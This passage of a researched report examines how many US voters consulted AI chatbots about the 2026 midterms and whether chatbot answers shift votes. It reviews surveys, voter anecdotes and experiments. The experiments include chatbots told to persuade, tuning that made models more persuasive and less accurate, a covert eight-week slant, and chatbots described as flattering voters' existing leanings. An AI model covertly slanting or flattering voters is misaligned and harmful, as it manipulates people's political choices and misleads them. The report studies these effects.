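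No human checked the judges' verdicts, and the researchers tested the models' answers but did not measure anyone's judgment. The benchmark varies the party in the question but not the person asking, so it can show whether a model describes the AfD less faithfully than it describes the Social Democrats, but not whether it describes the AfD differently to an AfD supporter. Researchers could test for that by adding a steer about the user's politics to the same prompts. The voting guides also contain a record of each party's actual position, which the Observatory's comparisons lack.

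## How many voters ask chatbots, and can the answers change votes?

Shortly before the midterms, about one in twelve US adults said they were using chatbots for election information. Experiments show that a chatbot can change political opinions when researchers tell it to argue for one side. There is much less evidence on whether chatbots' answers to voters' ordinary questions change votes. If they do, the effect on most election results is probably small, because few voters ask and some shifts would cancel out.

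### What the surveys asked

The 8% figure comes from Van Green (2026), *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*. From 12 to 18 October, the Pew Research Center asked 5,273 adults whether they were using chatbots "for information related to the 2026 elections". Those who said yes mainly wanted to learn about candidates or issues, or to check facts.

The final share may have been higher than 8%, because some voters probably didn't ask a chatbot until they had a ballot in front of them. But the share among people who voted could be lower, because the survey covers all adults and midterm voters tend to be older than the population as a whole. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use a chatbot.

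Other polls have produced very different numbers because they measured different things. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) covers chatbot use in general. *Where Americans get and trust political information* (Shin, 2026) uses a Washington University in St. Louis survey covering the past week. The polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters what they were likely to do for *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) covers both political use and voting decisions.

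| What people said | Share | Who and when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| They ever use an AI chatbot | 49% | Adults, February 2026 | Pew Research Center |
| They use one to get news | 13% | Adults, February 2026 | Pew Research Center |
| They got political information from one in the past week | About 20% | Adults, October 2025 | Shin |
| They never use one to inform themselves about politics | 56% | Adults, April 2026 | Verasight |
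| They are very or somewhat likely to use one to learn about candidates | 15% | Registered voters, May 2026 | *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* |
| They are using one for information related to the 2026 elections | 8% | Adults, October 2026 | Van Green |

The Verasight result implies that up to 44% of adults use chatbots for politics at least occasionally, more than five times the October figure. Both figures could be right, because someone who once asked ChatGPT how tariffs work would count in the April poll but not in the October one.

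Of the 20% in the Washington University survey, only a third chose finding information about politics when asked what they had used chatbots for that week. The rest may have come across political information while doing something else. That third is about 7% of adults, close to the October figure, although some of the 44% who said they had checked current events were probably looking for political news too.

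None of these figures measures how many people let a chatbot decide their vote. Verasight came closest by asking how comfortable people would be using one to help choose a midterm candidate. 63% said they weren't comfortable, but that doesn't mean the rest used a chatbot this way.

Pew also surveyed 10,247 adults from 9 to 15 November, after the election, for *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (Matsa, 2026). Only 1% named chatbots as their main source for the results, compared with 29% for television and 14% for search engines, according to the local news report *TV led for older adults following midterm results* (2026). These figures are a weak guide to how people chose candidates, because someone who used ChatGPT to decide how to vote could still have watched the results on television.

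### AI answers outside chatbots

Many more people see AI-written text in search results. In February, 60% of adults told Pew Research Center that they read the AI summaries above search results, and in May, 62% of registered voters said they were likely to use Google Search to learn about candidates. Nobody outside the search companies knows how many searches about candidates produce a summary. In February, Google replaced summaries with links for many election questions, at least for a time. The Observatory tracks chatbots, so it may miss the most common way voters see AI-written election information.

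In February, 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. ChatGPT was also more accurate than Claude in all three accuracy tests that allow a comparison. An average that counts every chatbot equally therefore probably makes the answers a typical user gets look less accurate than they are. Because ChatGPT has so many users, one slanted answer from it could also reach more people than the same answer from all its smaller rivals.

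(Some press reports understate how many people use chatbots to look things up. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) says that about 42% of chatbot users search for information with them. That is the share of all adults; among users it is 86%.)

### What voters do with the answers

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Jonathan Nagler, a political scientist at New York University, examined conversations with Grok and ChatGPT and found that between 5% and 18% of queries were political. People asked for facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than for judgments, such as which candidate to choose.

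Voters who ask a chatbot for help choosing can rely on it heavily. Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat, had 61 candidates for governor to choose from in the state's primary. He uploaded the ballot to Claude and asked which candidates fit his values, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026). After narrowing the choice to two Democrats, Xavier Becerra and Tom Steyer, he asked Claude about strategy and settled on Becerra. He finished the whole ballot in less than half an hour and called it "the most informed voting that I have ever done."

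Adam Johnson of West Virginia spent hours going through the ballot with ChatGPT. He usually votes Republican but avoids candidates from Donald Trump's Make America Great Again movement. When he asked about immigration, ChatGPT summarized the record of the Republican senator, Shelley Moore Capito. It said it had found less detail on the Democrat, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and had avoided assigning her "generic Democratic positions without evidence." Such an answer is careful, but it tells a voter more about the incumbent. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The New York Times that chatbots probably favor candidates who speak out more in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find.

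Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, similarly warned NPR that a chatbot may pick out material that supports the way a voter already leans, making the voter more confident without teaching them much. Siebelink's satisfaction could mean that the chatbot was informative or that it only made Siebelink feel informed.

Siebelink used a chatbot to choose between two members of his own party, so party labels couldn't help him. In Marketplace's *Should you use AI for election research?* (2026), Tyler Koch, another Californian, said he might use AI for "the more obscure elections". Journalists went looking for people like these, so their stories can't show how common such use is. They do suggest that a chatbot's answer is most likely to decide a vote when the race is obscure or the candidates share a party.

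### Chatbots told to persuade

The strongest evidence that chatbots can change political opinions comes from experiments in which researchers instructed the chatbots to persuade people. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports one set of these experiments. Adam Berinsky, one of the Observatory's leaders, co-wrote it. About two months before the 2024 presidential election, the researchers randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference between the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

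The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect researchers had measured for television-style advertisements in 2016 and 2020. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Americans may have been harder to persuade because most had made up their minds about Trump years earlier.

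A 3.9-point shift on this scale is likely to change the votes only of people near the middle. Someone who moves from 10 to 14, where 100 means complete support for Harris, will still vote for Trump. The shift therefore doesn't mean that 3.9% of Trump voters switched.

The chatbots mostly persuaded people by politely giving them facts and evidence, and they became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Some of their claims were inaccurate, and in all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more of them.

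A second team studied what makes a chatbot more persuasive. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in Science in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A chatbot with everything tuned for persuasion moved people who initially disagreed by about 26 points on a 100-point scale. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

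Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. This is relevant to the Observatory, which tracks how answers change with what a chatbot knows about the user. But the researchers had already chosen the position the chatbot would argue for. They didn't test whether learning a voter's party changes which position a chatbot presents more favorably.

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat debate champions at changing minds. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because participants in other experiments only had to move a slider or tick a box. But giving money is different from voting, and a charity appeal doesn't have to overcome party loyalty.

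### Why these experiments measure something else

In all of these studies, researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade participants toward one side. Voters who ask ChatGPT about a Senate race are using a chatbot that its developer has trained to avoid taking sides. The participants also agreed to spend several minutes on one political subject, whereas a voter can stop reading after two sentences.

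Ordinary answers probably have smaller effects than these in a presidential race. But a voter who wants help choosing between two unfamiliar candidates for judge has no existing opinion, and a single sentence might decide their vote without any attempt at persuasion.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) comes closer to the situation that worries the Observatory's team, in which users don't know that the chatbot's answers are slanted. In this experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against participants' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinion by 21 points.

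The large gap suggests that concentrated argument persuades people much more than a slant scattered through everyday use. The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, so its users may have seen few arguments, but that is also true of most people who use chatbots. The result covers one economic policy, so it is weaker evidence about candidates, especially little-known ones. A chatbot that argues against a user's views may also meet more resistance than one that quietly supports them.

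### Chatbots asked for information

Other experiments don't instruct the chatbot to persuade. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), 935 registered US voters discussed the 2024 presidential race with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. Joe Biden, then the Democratic candidate, led Trump by 0.7 points among the participants before the conversations and by 4.6 points afterwards.

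That is a change of 3.9 points in the lead, or about 2 points in Biden's share of the vote if everyone chose one of the two. It is the most direct evidence that a chatbot can change votes even when it isn't instructed to persuade, but the study compared the same people before and after the conversations, and some may have changed their answer because they guessed what the study was about. The study also couldn't identify which part of the conversations caused the shift. Developers have since replaced all three models and now put more work into political even-handedness, so the size and direction of the effect could be quite different today.

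*Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), by Fisher, Feng and colleagues, tests how slanted answers affect political decisions. Participants talked freely with a liberal, conservative or neutral model while forming opinions on obscure policies and dividing a city's budget. Those who used a slanted model moved toward its position, even when their own party held the opposite one. The researchers built in the slant deliberately, so the study doesn't measure how biased real chatbots are.

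People can also learn from chatbots. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran randomized trials in which 2,858 people in the UK researched political issues either with a chatbot or by searching the web. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. The researchers also surveyed 2,499 people and estimated that 13% of eligible UK voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 general election.

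Equal gains on average don't rule out harm from particular answers. Marketplace's David Brancaccio found that Claude gave plenty of useful information about a campaign finance measure on California's ballot but summed up the measure as giving candidates more funding choices. Brancaccio, who had covered the subject for years, thought the measure was really about the influence of big money. A voter could pass a factual quiz after reading Claude's summary and still vote differently than they would have after reading Brancaccio's.

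A changed vote isn't necessarily a bad outcome. A voter who wants lower property taxes might reasonably switch after learning from a chatbot that their preferred candidate plans to raise them. To call the change a problem, researchers would have to show that the chatbot's answer was wrong or left out something important.

### From individual shifts to election results

The effect on an election depends on how many voters consult chatbots and how far the answers move them. If *r* is the share of voters who consult one and *e* is the average change in a candidate's support among those voters, the change in the candidate's total share is:

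$$\Delta = r \times e$$

If 10% of voters consult a chatbot and support for one candidate rises by 2 points among them, the candidate's total share rises by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points. These numbers are invented, though 2 points is about what Potter and colleagues measured. With a million voters, 100,000 consult a chatbot and a net 2,000 of them switch to the candidate. In a two-candidate race, each switch also takes a vote from the opponent, so the lead changes by 4,000 votes, or 0.4 points.

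| Voters who consult a chatbot | Average shift among them | Change in total share | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1 point | 0.08 points | 0.16 points |
| 10% | 2 points | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 4 points | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |

Most US elections aren't close enough for the shifts in the first two rows to change the result, but a few are. In 2024, the Democrat Adam Gray won California's 13th congressional district by 187 votes out of about 211,000. A change of 0.4 points in the lead would have moved the margin by more than 800 votes. When control of the House depends on a handful of seats, a small shift in one or two districts can affect which party wins it.

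*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* argues that the 15% of voters who planned to use chatbots could decide close races. This is possible, but many of those voters had already picked a party. Among people undecided between the parties in the race for Congress, only 9% said they were likely to use a chatbot. If 5% of the electorate were undecided (an invented number), these likely users would make up 0.45% of all voters. If they would otherwise have split evenly, but chatbots led them all to vote for the same candidate, the lead would change by only 0.45 points.

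Shifts in opposite directions also cancel. If half of the 10% move 2 points toward the Democrat and the other half move 2 points toward the Republican, the total doesn't change:

$$0.05 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 2 = 0$$

A chatbot that tells all its users what they want to hear would have roughly this effect if similar numbers from each party used it. In the survey Shin analyzed, 22% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats had got political information from a chatbot in the past week. If the groups were 6% and 4% of all voters instead of 5% each, a net 0.04 points would remain. The voters would still have changed, and the two sides would be further apart, but nobody could detect this from the election result.

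If ChatGPT describes one candidate less favorably to Republicans and Democrats alike, the shifts all go the same way and don't cancel out. This uniform slant would matter more to who wins than the gap between answers to "I am a Republican" and "I am a Democrat", which the Observatory's steers are best at revealing.

A chatbot's effect on the vote also depends on how soon before voting people use it. If about 40% of a persuasive effect survives for a month, as in the UK experiments, a 2-point shift in early October would shrink to about 0.8 points by Election Day. If that shift occurred among 10% of voters, it would change a candidate's total share by 0.08 points. The effect has no time to fade when voters show a chatbot a photo of their ballot and fill it in on the spot, as some did this year. These voters may also be using the chatbot for the contests they know least about, where its effect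 is likely to be largest and the winner may need only a few hundred votes.
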